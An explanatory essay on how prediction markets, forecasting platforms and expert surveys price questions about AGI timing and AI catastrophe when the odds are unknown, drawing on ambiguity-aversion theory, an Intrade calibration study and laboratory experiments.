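# How forecasting markets and expert surveys price AI questions whose probabilities are unknown

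## What a price on an AI question means when nobody knows the odds

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. Forecasting platforms and expert surveys collect probabilities for the same kinds of event without trading. All of these now produce estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people across nearly all intellectual work, a threshold known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows the true probability of either. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated it from risk, where people can measure the odds. Many experiments have found that people dislike betting on unknown odds. If traders and forecasters share that dislike, the published numbers on AI could be lower or higher than the evidence supports.

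Traders on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, bet on when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will achieve AGI. In prices that the analysis site Octagon AI copied before mid-March 2026, a contract worth $1 if the answer is yes sold for 16 cents for "before 2027", 28 cents for "before 2028" and 48 cents for "before 2030". Under the rule that Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces, the contract pays only if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, though people commonly read the cents as the percentage chance of AGI itself. It would pay nothing if OpenAI reached AGI without announcing it, and might pay in full if OpenAI announced it falsely.

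On Manifold, trading also sets the probability, but users bet play money and risk only points and reputation. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten once spent $200 of play money to push the probability that Manifold's founder would face a felony charge from 5 percent to 95 percent. Within an hour, other users had pushed it back to 5 percent. Trading sets the probability on an AGI question in the same way, but users have much less information to guide their corrections.

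Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities or dates instead of trading contracts. The platform scores them once the outcome is known, and its headline figure is the community's median. In early 2026, according to the forecasting site Mantic, the median date from more than 1,800 forecasters for the first general AI system was October 2032. Surveys have neither contracts nor scoring. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was about 2059, according to Mantic's summary. The two dates are about 27 years apart, but the definitions and respondents differed, and AI progressed for several years between the two forecasts.

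Most of the numbers on AI risk come from surveys and forecasting exercises. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two. In one study, 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, gave a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction through AI by the end of the century, and a 2.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills most people by 2200. No exchange appears to list a contract on AI-driven extinction, since nobody would survive to collect, and play money and forecasting points have the same problem. The closest thing to a price is a private bet. The economist Bryan Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes paying $250 to a man who will return $500, adjusted for inflation,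 if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

### YES, NO and the dollar they share

A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so a trader who holds both will receive $1. If the pair cost 95 cents, anyone could buy both and make 5 cents. If it cost $1.05, traders could put up $1 for a new pair and sell the two contracts for a 5-cent profit. Ignoring fees and the wait for payment, the two prices therefore have to sum to $1.

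Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that an AI milestone will be reached, but YES trades at 30 cents. NO then trades at 70 cents, when the evidence supports a price of 60. YES is 10 cents too low and NO is 10 cents too high, so anyone who says that AI contracts are cheap has to specify whether they mean YES or NO.

The quotes on real exchanges sum to a little more than $1 because websites usually show the price of buying each side. Octagon AI's copy lists YES on "before 2030" at 48 cents and NO at 57, a total of $1.05. Buying NO at 57 cents amounts to selling YES at 43, so the market's implied probability is somewhere between 43 and 48 percent, and the "48 percent" in the summary is the top of that range. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a page about the AI company's stock-market debut, displays the midpoint instead. For a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75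 trillion, YES costs 68.3 cents and NO costs 37.3, so a seller of YES gets 62.7 cents, and the percentage at the top of the page is 65.5. A discount smaller than the gap between the buying and selling prices would be hard to see and even harder to profit from.

### When a price equals the average belief

The usual argument for reading prices as probabilities is that a wrong price lets traders make easy money. If a contract paying $1 when the sun rises tomorrow cost 20 cents, Astral Codex Ten points out, anyone could quintuple their savings overnight, and buyers would push the price up until the opportunity vanished. A trader wants to buy or sell unless the price matches her own belief. This explains how one trader behaves, but not what price a crowd will reach when its members disagree.

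Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, found conditions under which the price lands exactly on the average belief. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, facing a YES price p, buys

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and a negative x is a sale. Take three traders with $100 each who put the event at 10, 20 and 60 percent. At a price of 30 cents the 10 percent trader sells about 95 contracts, the 20 percent trader sells about 48, and the 60 percent trader buys about 143. Sales equal purchases, and 30 percent is also the average of the three beliefs. The match is no accident of the numbers: demand rises in a straight line with q, so the orders cancel at the mean.

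This result depends on several assumptions. Traders' wealth must be unrelated to their beliefs; otherwise the price gives more weight to richer traders' beliefs. Traders must also have no other stake in the event, which is a problem for AGI questions because AGI's arrival could change the value of their jobs and savings. Finally, only logarithmic utility produces the straight line. If traders are less risk-averse than that, the price moves towards 50 cents, and if they are more risk-averse, it moves towards zero or a dollar. In simulations with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz mostly found gaps of less than a percentage point between price and average belief, though the gaps grew when they doubled the spread.

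They were answering an objection that Charles Manski had circulated in 2004. The final version, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005), assumes that traders care only about expected winnings and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At 25 cents, $100 buys 400 YES contracts, but only 133 NO contracts at 75 cents, so supply and demand balance when three people bet on NO for every one who bets on YES. A price of 25 cents therefore shows that a quarter of the traders put the probability above 25 percent, but not how far above. If that quarter is certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability just under 25 percent, the average belief is about 44 percent. If that quarter puts it just over 25 percent and everyone else is certain the event won't happen, the average is about 6 percent.

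In general, the average belief at a price of p can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For Kalshi's price of 48 cents, that range is 23 to 73 percent.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this the worst case, and some evidence supports them. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's victory cost 55 cents, while polls showed that 62 percent of the public expected him to win. Under every combination of risk attitude and belief pattern they tried, the average belief that fit both figures was between 54 and 59 percent. But a close election favors their argument, because their models give the smallest errors around 50 cents, when beliefs cluster around a middle value. Manski's range is widest at that price because he allows for a crowd split into two opposing camps. Opinion on AI risk looks at least somewhat split in this way. Caplan, for example, scoffs at the idea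 of AI-driven extinction, while the people betting against him stake money on it.

A laboratory test does not clearly support either theory. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin sorted participants into markets by measured risk aversion and found no significant effect on prices. The trading format mattered more. Prices came closer to the average belief in a continuous auction, where people could watch each other's offers, than in a one-shot auction, where prices stayed nearer the uninformed 50. Participants also shifted their beliefs towards the prices they had seen rather than towards the truth. If traders on AI questions do the same, agreement between a market and its traders is weak evidence that either is right.

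### Rewarding a forecast without a market

To encourage honest forecasts, a scored platform uses a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score is the square of the difference between them, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. If she believes 30 percent, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. This is the best expected score she can get, and saying either 10 percent or 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

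Probability Football, a free contest that Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied, used a rescaled version of this rule for American football games and told players that truthful reports earn the most. About 40 percent of players still reported complete certainty in at least a tenth of their games, and they made up only 5 percent of the top scorers. Players could learn quickly that exaggerating their certainty lowered their scores, because a season had about 260 games. People who forecast whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s may wait years for a score, and survey respondents never get one.

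### Ellsberg's two urns

So far we have assumed that every trader and forecaster has a single probability in mind. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) describe its simplest form in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red from the 50-50 urn, so they seem to think red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. But most also prefer the 50-50 urn when betting on black, which would suggest they think black has less than an even chance too. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so no single probability of red fits both choices. Both choices do fit ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown odds in an otherwise similar bet.

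The same idea applies to a pair of contracts. A person might pay 50 cents for a bet on either colour from the known urn but only 40 cents for a bet on either colour from the unknown one. Red and black can't both sell at that discount, because the pair is worth $1. If each costs 50 cents, she buys neither. Her dislike of unknown odds gives her a reason to stay out of the market, but not to favour NO over YES.

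The same dislike has a different effect under a scoring rule, where a forecaster has to report a probability. In one common model of ambiguity aversion, she considers a range of probabilities and judges each possible report by its worst expected score within that range. If the range is 20 to 40 percent, a report of 30 percent has a worst-case expected Brier score of 0.25. A report of 40 percent has 0.24, the lowest available, so she reports 40. For a range of 60 to 80 percent she would report 60, so this kind of caution moves forecasts towards 50 percent.

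Psychologists disagree about why people make the urn choices they do, and the answer affects who would avoid an AI bet. One explanation is that people hate to look ignorant. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which students who knew football but not politics preferred betting on games to betting on chance of the same probability, and preferred chance to betting on elections. Students who knew politics but not football had the opposite preferences. If this explanation is right, a trader who thinks she understands AI may prefer a bet with unknown odds and pay extra for it. In other experiments, the aversion to unknown odds was weaker when nobody could have the relevant information and stronger when someone else had it. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but Kalshi's contract pays out based on what OpenAI announces, and OpenAI's staff know more than outsiders about what that is likely to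 be.

### Three meanings of a discount

The claim that AI questions trade at a discount could mean that YES is priced below the probability the available evidence supports. That would require something that lowers the price of YES but not of NO. The aversion to unknown odds illustrated by Ellsberg's urns doesn't favor either side, since an exchange could reword "AGI before 2030" as "no AGI before 2030" and swap the labels without changing what anyone knows.

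When nobody knows the odds, prices may also be pulled towards 50 cents, so that contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. Kalshi's price of 16 cents for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2027 would then be too high. A companion market, whose terms appear in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, had 71 percent for an announcement by any company before 2030, which would be too low. An observer who looked at only one of these markets would report a premium from the first or a discount from the second. *On the Observational Implications of Knightian Uncertainty* (Hassett and Zhong, 2017) derives this pattern from a model in which traders who are unsure of the odds don't trade within a range of prices.

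Ambiguity aversion could also mean that fewer people trade, whatever happens to the price, but trading volume is hard to interpret. By the morning of October 28, 2026, $6 million had changed hands on a Polymarket contract about the timing of Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Nobody knew the odds of that event either, so unknown odds evidently do not keep traders away when a contract is plainly worded and likely to resolve within weeks. A distant AGI contract has neither advantage, and it also carries a lock-up cost, the return that traders forgo while their money is tied up. Low trading volume in AGI contracts would therefore be weak evidence of ambiguity aversion.

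### The missing benchmark

Measuring a discount requires both the contract's price and the event's true probability. For most contracts, a researcher can estimate that probability by collecting many that traded at the same price, say 30 cents, and checking whether about 30 percent of them paid out. If the true probability were 40 percent, it would take roughly 80 independent contracts to distinguish the ten-point gap from luck. A five-point gap would take more than 300.

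AGI will arrive at most once, so neither an announcement in 2029 nor the lack of one would show whether 48 cents had been too low or too high. The several deadlines on Kalshi are not separate trials, because a single announcement settles all of them that remain open. The volume claim also lacks a benchmark, because nobody can observe how many people would have traded the same contract had they known the odds.

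Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is harsher in The Irish Times. She argues that AI forecasts are scattered because the forecasters are clueless, so the numbers convey little about the world. The forecasts do vary widely, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But the variation doesn't show that they are biased in one direction, which would be needed to justify discounting them.

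Researchers can still test these prices indirectly. Hassett and Zhong examine past contracts on other events with unknown odds, whose outcomes are now known. If dislike of unknown odds distorts those prices, it may also distort prices on AI questions. Experimenters can also fill the urn themselves, so that only they know the true proportion. Short-term AI questions, such as those on a benchmark score or a product release, resolve often enough to build a record, though accuracy over three months may not carry over to ten years. Researchers can also put one question, in the same words, to real-money traders, play-money traders and survey respondents. Earlier work on football games found real-money and play-money markets about equally accurate, so a large gap between them on AGI would need explaining.

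The easiest checks are logical. A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than the same contract with an earlier one, and a contract on "any company" should never cost less than the same contract on "OpenAI". Kalshi's prices pass both checks, but consistent prices can still all be 20 points too low. The most direct comparison would have the same traders price AI questions and questions of known probability, matched in horizon, wording and stakes. No published study appears to have done this.

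## How unknown odds should change a price, and a test on Intrade

A dislike of unknown odds gives a trader no reason to prefer NO to YES, but it can still move a price, because it makes people trade less, and buying and selling may fall by different amounts. Hassett and Zhong calculated how far the price should move, then looked for the effect in old contracts from Intrade, an exchange that ran from 2003 to 2013. The traders in their model have the same logarithmic utility as those of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, but each considers a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

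### Choosing by the worst case

To turn a trader's range of probabilities into a decision, Hassett and Zhong use a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The trader calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in her range, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

The rule accounts for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. If someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent, and cares only about expected winnings, a bet that pays $1 on red is worth 40 cents to her. The same bet on black is also worth 40 cents, because the chance of either colour could be as low as 40 percent.

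*Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (Roh and Ye, 2015) restates Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof that a person's choices satisfy six conditions exactly when she behaves as if she had a set of probabilities and judged every option by its worst case. The theorem does not explain why the set is wide or narrow. Either limited evidence or a cautious temperament could widen it, and the model uses the same number for both.

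It is unclear how well the rule describes people. *Dual Scoring*, a paper on forecasting rewards, mentions a test on choices people made in experiments, in which the worst-case model seemed to do no better than ordinary expected utility with a single probability. The results below therefore show how unknown odds would affect prices if traders were cautious in this way.

### The no-trade range

A trader's probability range has a midpoint q and extends δ to either side. If q is 40 percent and δ is 4 points, her range runs from 36 to 44 percent. She judges each trade by its worst case. If she buys YES, she loses money when the event doesn't happen, so her worst case is 36 percent. If she sells YES, it is 44 percent. She therefore buys below 36 cents, sells above 44 cents, and does nothing in between. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang derived this no-trade range for investors in 1992.

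Outside the range, she trades like someone who is sure of the less favourable end. With wealth y and a YES price of p, her holding x is

x = y(q − δ − p) / (p(1 − p)) when p is below q − δ,

x = y(q + δ − p) / (p(1 − p)) when p is above q + δ,

and zero otherwise. A negative x is again a sale. At a price of 30 cents, a trader with $100 who was sure of 40 percent would buy about 48 contracts. With δ at 0.04 she buys about 29, so unknown odds shrink her order even at a price she finds attractive.

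Two traders with the same δ will trade with each other only if the buyer's lowest probability is above the seller's highest, so their central estimates must be more than 2δ apart. That is 8 percentage points when δ is 0.04 and 50 when δ is 0.25.

At the extreme, a trader who considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent possible won't take any position that could lose money. Roh and Ye show that this describes the auctioneer in a pari-mutuel market, the system used at racetracks. The losers' stakes pay the winners, so the organiser doesn't need to estimate each horse's chances.

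### Ten traders and one price

In a hypothetical market of ten traders with $100 each, seven put an event's probability at 5 percent and three put it at 40 percent. If they are all sure of their estimates, the price is their average estimate, 15.5 cents. Each of the three buys about 187 contracts and each of the seven sells about 80, so 561 contracts change hands, or about 5.6 per dollar of one trader's wealth.

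Now let δ be 0.04 for everyone. The seven sceptics have a range of 1 to 9 percent and judge a sale at 9. The three believers have a range of 36 to 44 percent and judge a purchase at 36. Since everyone has the same wealth, orders balance when

7 × (p − 0.09) = 3 × (0.36 − p),

which gives a price of 17.1 cents. Each believer now buys about 133 contracts and each sceptic sells about 57, for a total of 400, or 4.0 per dollar. If the average belief of 15.5 percent is what the evidence supports, unknown odds have created a premium of 1.6 cents on an unlikely event.

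The price rises because there are more sceptics. Every trader moves 4 points towards the other side, but seven people are holding back from selling and only three from buying. Hassett and Zhong derive a formula for any mix of beliefs, which can be written as

price = average central estimate + δ(2F − 1).

F is the share of traders whose central estimate lies below the price, averaged over points within δ of it. In the example F is 0.7, so the price rises by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. The shift cannot exceed δ, and it is zero only when F is exactly one half, which Hassett and Zhong prove is rare.

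Under the formula, an unlikely event can also be underpriced. Suppose three of the ten traders put the event at 5 percent and seven at 40. The average belief is 29.5 percent, and the same δ lowers the price to 27.9 cents. Whether the price rises or falls depends on which camp is larger or, when wealth differs, which has more money. Unknown odds should therefore raise the price of YES when a few confident believers in an early AGI date trade against many sceptics, and lower it for a later deadline by which most traders expect AGI.

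These effects on price are small compared with those on trading. In the original example the price moves by 1.6 cents, well below the gap of about 5 cents between the buying and selling prices on Kalshi's AGI contract, while trading falls by more than a quarter. Hassett and Zhong prove that trading always falls as δ rises. If the ten traders' ranges kept widening (with the sceptics' cut off at zero), trading would stop when δ reached 0.175, by which point the price would have risen to 22.5 cents.

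The fall in trading depends on everyone disliking unknown odds. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) also assumes logarithmic utility, but allows some traders to like unknown odds, as people who feel expert in a subject sometimes seem to. These traders want larger positions, but that doesn't guarantee more trades. They may want to buy more than cautious traders will sell, and there may be no price at which the orders balance.

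Hassett and Zhong's traders also learn nothing from the price, although real traders watch each other. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies a market where traders do learn from the price. It considers contracts whose prices would end up reflecting everyone's private information if each trader had a single probability. When some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, prices can fail to reflect all of that information, and the opening price chosen by an uninformed market maker can affect how much of it the final price contains. The paper reports the same effects in a laboratory market. For an AGI contract, this means that additional information held by traders might never be reflected in the price.

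### The same caution under a scoring rule

On a scored platform, the same worst-case rule pushes reports towards 50 percent, and for an unlikely event the push can be large. Consider someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. If she reports r and the true probability is t, her expected Brier score is

r² + t(1 − 2r).

For any report below 50 percent, this expression grows with t, so her worst case is always t = 20 percent. A report of 1 percent has a worst-case score of about 0.196, and a report of 10 percent has 0.17. She reports 20 percent because that gives the lowest possible worst-case score, 0.16.

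As a trader, the same person would buy YES only below 1 cent and sell it only above 20 cents, so at 10 cents she would do nothing. Because she is cautious, she enters on the platform the highest probability she considers possible, but her caution directly affects the market price only if that price leaves her range. This follows from the worst-case rule and is not an observation of how any forecaster behaves.

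Published theory supports the calculation. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general result about choosing the report with the best worst-case expected score. If the scoring rule rewards honesty and some technical conditions hold, this cautious report is the probability in the range at which even a forecaster who knew the true probability would expect the worst score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who knows the probability is t expects a penalty of t(1 − t), which is about 0.01 at 1 percent, 0.16 at 20 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. The cautious report is therefore the probability in the range closest to 50 percent, and the same is true under the logarithmic score.

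Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, adds that a worst-case forecaster always reports a probability from her own range, and that for each probability in the range, some scoring rule would make her report it. Suppose the platform uses the Brier score but adds one penalty point whenever the event does not happen, whatever the forecaster said. Someone with a single probability would ignore the penalty, because her report can't affect it. For the forecaster with the 1 to 20 percent range, the worst case is now 1 percent, so she reports 1 percent instead of 20.

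A personal stake in the outcome could work like that penalty. Her score might be worth money, and she might lose a similar amount if AGI did not arrive. A worst-case forecaster who added the two together might then report the bottom of her range for AGI. So it is risky to infer a fixed upward bias in reports of small probabilities.

If the same ten traders used a platform that applies the Brier score, the seven sceptics would report 9 percent and the three believers 44 percent. The average report would be 19.5 percent and the median 9 percent, whereas the same beliefs would produce a market price of 17.1 cents. A gap between a market and a forecasting platform therefore does not show that traders and forecasters hold different beliefs, especially when the platform publishes a median.

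Platforms could ask for the range itself, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that no fixed scoring rule can give forecasters a strict incentive to report it honestly. An honest report of "1 to 20 percent" would have to score as well as "1 percent" if 1 percent were right, and as well as "20 percent" if 20 percent were right. Only a rule that gives every report the same score can meet this condition for every range, and under such a rule forecasters gain nothing by being honest.

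Their solution adds a decision-maker who will use the forecast. She tells the forecaster in advance how likely she is to use each weighting of the probabilities in the range. After the forecaster reports the range, she draws a weighting at random, uses it to make her decision, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. In theory, this rewards honest ranges, but it needs a decision with a measurable payoff, which is hard to imagine for a forecast of AI catastrophe.

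### Why prices should stick near the middle

To test their model, Hassett and Zhong needed a pattern in the prices that other explanations would not produce. They assumed that some traders are informed, meaning that their range of probabilities is centred on the true one, and that the other traders' ranges are centred at points scattered across the scale.

Suppose half the traders are informed, the other half have central estimates spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent, and δ is 0.1. If the true probability is 55 percent, the informed traders' range is 45 to 65 percent. At a price of 50 cents they don't trade. The uninformed buyers and sellers balance, so the price stays at 50 cents and contains nothing of what the informed traders know. The same happens for any true probability between 40 and 60 percent. It would happen even if 99 percent of the traders were informed. Solving the model for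 other probabilities gives these prices:

| True probability | Price when everyone is sure | Price when δ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 cents | 33 cents |
| 30% | 40 cents | 44 cents |
| 40% | 45 cents | 50 cents |
| 60% | 55 cents | 50 cents |
| 70% | 60 cents | 56 cents |
| 90% | 70 cents | 67 cents |

Prices in the middle column are already pulled towards 50 cents. Uninformed traders alone cause this, and unknown odds add only 3 to 5 cents in this example. Overpricing of unlikely events is therefore poor evidence of ambiguity aversion.

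The distinctive sign is the flat stretch at 50 cents. In a large sample, about 40 percent of contracts priced just under 50 cents would pay out, compared with about 60 percent of those priced just over 50 cents. A graph of outcomes against prices would therefore jump by 2δ, which is 20 points here. The jump is at 50 cents because the uninformed traders' estimates are symmetrical around that price. If their estimates leaned towards low or high probabilities, the jump would be at a lower or higher price.

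### Fifty bins of political bets

Intrade listed contracts on elections, film awards, company bosses, the weather and much else. Hassett and Zhong took an archive of its prices and recorded how each event turned out. When several contracts concerned the same uncertainty, such as the 53 on the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, they kept one at random. That left 2,509 contracts, including 897 on politics and 1,157 on entertainment.

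They sorted the contracts by price, divided them into 50 bins of equal size, and calculated the share of contracts in each bin that paid out. Each bin of political contracts held about 18. They did this once with prices from the first day of trading and once with prices from the last day before the outcome, then repeated both with 30 bins.

A straight line fitted to the political bins had a slope of 0.95 on the first day and 1.03 on the last, where a slope of 1 means that the frequency of YES outcomes rises one-for-one with price. Both lines were close to perfect calibration, even though some of these markets opened years before the event. Intrade's political contracts show no sign of a large, general discount on YES.

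Hassett and Zhong then used two tests for a break in the line. The F test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at the most favourable break. The moving-sum test looks for a run of neighbouring bins that all fall on the same side of the single line. The percentages below are significance levels, so lower ones mean stronger evidence against a single line.

| Contracts and day | Bins | F test | Moving-sum test | Estimated break |
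|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, first day | 50 | no break | no break | 45–47 cents |
| Politics, first day | 30 | no break | break (5%) | 43–47 cents |
| Politics, last day | 50 | break (0.1%) | break (5%) | 57–69 cents |
| Politics, last day | 30 | break (0.1%) | break (5%) | 60–75 cents |
| Entertainment, first day | 50 | no break | no break | 50 cents |
| Entertainment, first day | 30 | no break | no break | 68–73 cents |
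| Entertainment, last day | 50 | break (0.1%) | break (10%) | 50–51 cents |
| Entertainment, last day | 30 | break (0.1%) | no break | 44–49 cents |

The clearest result comes from political contracts on the last day. At the lower edge of the break, around 57 cents, 33 percent of the contracts paid out, compared with 83 percent at the upper edge, around 69 cents. Hassett and Zhong estimate δ as half of this 50-point difference, or about 0.25. A typical trader's range of probabilities would then be 50 points wide on the day before an election was decided.

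### How much the jump can bear

The estimate of 0.25 for δ comes from two bins of 18 contracts each. In the bin priced at 57 cents, 6 contracts (33 percent) paid out, and in the bin priced at 69 cents, 15 (83 percent) did. If the prices had been exactly right, the first bin would have had 6 or fewer winners about 4 percent of the time, and the second would have had 15 or more about 14 percent of the time. Neither result is remarkable given 50 bins and a procedure that searches for the best place to break the line. With this much sampling error, the true gap between the two bins could be anywhere from about 22 to 78 points. Their prices also differ by 12 cents, so outcomes should differ by 12 points even in a perfect market, and subtracting those points lowers δ to about 0.19.

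A δ of 0.25 doesn't fit the model either. Hassett and Zhong require every trader's range to lie between 0 and 100 percent, so a δ of 0.25 would put every central estimate between 25 and 75 percent. Nobody would sell below 50 cents or buy above 50 cents, so no two people would trade at any price. Yet people did trade on Intrade, and on the last day many prices were close to zero or a dollar. The range must have been much narrower for those contracts, and a single δ can't describe the whole market.

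The slopes of the lines on either side of the break are also a problem for the model, in which prices move less than true probabilities do. In the example with δ at 0.1, going from 70 to 90 percent raises the price by only about 11 cents. The share of events that happen should therefore rise by at least one percentage point for each extra cent of price on both sides of the jump. For political contracts on the last day, it rose by only 0.62 points below the break and 0.46 above it. Mixing contracts with different amounts of ambiguity might flatten the lines, but it would also make the size of the jump harder to interpret.

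Flat ends and a steep middle could just as well come from a smooth S-shaped curve. Both break tests check whether a single straight line fits, and a smooth curve can fail that test without any jump. Prices that lagged behind the last day's news could produce such a curve. A taste for long shots or trouble judging small probabilities could also produce one, and both are among the older explanations Hassett and Zhong cite for the pull towards 50 cents.

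The timing also fits their interpretation poorly. They argue that traders learned about the risks as the event approached, since prices moved towards zero and a dollar, but that ambiguity remained until the end. They compare politics to an urn that someone replaces after every draw, so earlier draws give no information about the next one. But the F test found no break on the first day, when traders presumably knew least. The first-day data are noisier, which may have hidden a jump, but finding ambiguity only in the final prices doesn't show that it was there earlier and persisted.

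The first day is the better comparison for AI questions, because a contract on AGI before 2030 is more like a political market that opened years before the vote than one that will settle tomorrow. Prices on distant events may be distorted because traders have to wait for their money, so even a clear first-day break could have been due to that wait.

Entertainment contracts give weaker support. The F test rejected a single line on the last day, but the moving-sum test did so only at the 10 percent level with 50 bins and not at all with 30. The estimated break also moved from about 50 cents to between 44 and 49. Hassett and Zhong suggest that traders learn less about film awards and box-office takings because public taste is hard to research. If so, one might have expected more ambiguity and a bigger jump there than in politics.

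Newer data also show prices pulled towards 50 cents, but do not settle the cause. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small profits. The paper explains this pattern through the dealings between makers, who post offers, and takers, who accept them. Laboratory markets can isolate the effect of unknown odds more directly. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Price Formation and Trading Behavior* (Li, Ockenfels and Wilde, 2021) used one and found that ambiguity reduced both prices and trading.

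Intrade's data can't show whether any of this applies to AI, because none of the archive's 18 event categories is AI. The closest are technologies, with 65 markets, and science, with 20. Together they would fill fewer than five of the 18-contract bins that Hassett and Zhong used for politics, even before removing related contracts.

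## What laboratory markets show about unknown odds

Intrade's prices reflect the effect of unknown odds together with late news, long waits and whatever else moved its traders. In a laboratory, an experimenter can fill two urns, tell people what is in only one of them and compare what they pay for bets on each. Researchers have done this with people who price bets alone and with people who trade against each other. The discount on bets with unknown odds is easier to find when people price alone.

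### Pricing a bet alone

In *Ambiguity aversion*, Krahnen, Ockenfels and Wilde (2013) gave 138 people in Frankfurt tickets that paid €10 or nothing, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 100. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then drew a random offer between €0 and €10. If the offer was at least the asking price, the participant sold the ticket at the offered price, and otherwise kept it. Because the asking price affects whether the ticket sells but not how much the seller receives, people do best by stating what the ticket is worth to them.

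In one series, participants knew only the minimum number of balls of each colour and chose the winning colour themselves. The table shows their asking prices in euros. The worst-case price is what Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule implies for someone who cares only about expected winnings.

| Possible number of white balls | Worst-case price | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
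| Exactly 50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 to 55 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| 35 to 65 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 25 to 75 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 to 90 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.65 | 5.00 |

The median price for the urns participants knew least about was roughly 25 to 30 percent below €5. Dislike of risk cannot explain this, because the median participant valued the known 50-50 urn at exactly €5. Fear of a rigged urn cannot explain it either, at least for participants who realised that picking the winning colour by tossing a coin would give them an even chance whatever the urn contained.

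Participants differed widely. At least a quarter ignored the ambiguity, while the lower-quartile price matched the worst-case price in the middle rows. In a separate task, participants chose between a ticket and a sure €6. Of the 123 who answered with a single switching point, 19 behaved as the worst-case rule predicts, 81 were less averse to unknown odds, 16 were neutral and 3 liked unknown odds. The rule that Hassett and Zhong used for all their traders therefore fits about 15 percent of these participants.

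Someone who knows nothing about an urn and asks €3.65, the median price, acts as if the chance lay between 36.5 and 63.5 percent, so δ, the half-width of that range, is about 0.135. Hassett and Zhong's estimate for political traders on Intrade the day before the outcome was 0.25. It would be odd if those traders, who had polls and news to go on, were almost twice as cautious as someone who knew nothing about the urn.

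The 25 to 30 percent figure is not robust. Krahnen and colleagues had participants price an urn with a completely unknown mix of two colours three times, under different descriptions. The median prices were €4.26, €3.65 and €4.90, which are discounts of 15, 27 and 2 percent. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task, since 37 percent bet on black when they knew only that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn were white.

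People may put a low price on a bet with unknown odds because they are pessimistic about the odds, dislike risk, or dislike not knowing the odds. Li and Wilde (2021), in *Separating the Effects of Beliefs and Attitudes on Pricing under Ambiguity*, separated these three effects with 102 participants in Frankfurt. Each participant guessed how many of an urn's 100 balls were white and priced a ticket that paid €3.75 if a white ball was drawn. Each also priced the same ticket for an urn known to contain the number of white balls they had guessed.

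Suppose a participant guesses 45 white balls, values the known urn's ticket at 43 percent of the prize and values the unknown urn's at 38 percent. Someone neutral in every respect would value the unknown urn's ticket at 50 percent. Of the 12-point shortfall, 5 points come from her belief, 2 from dislike of risk and 5 from dislike of unknown odds. Economists call this last part the ambiguity premium, meaning the extra return a buyer demands, so a larger premium means a lower price.

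On average, participants priced the unknown ticket 13.4 percent below the neutral value. The ambiguity premium was 10.7 percent, nearly 80 percent of that discount. On a $1 contract with even odds, that premium is about 5 cents. Neither beliefs nor dislike of risk had an effect clearly different from zero. The median participant's total discount was 4 percent, so a minority with large discounts pulled up the average.

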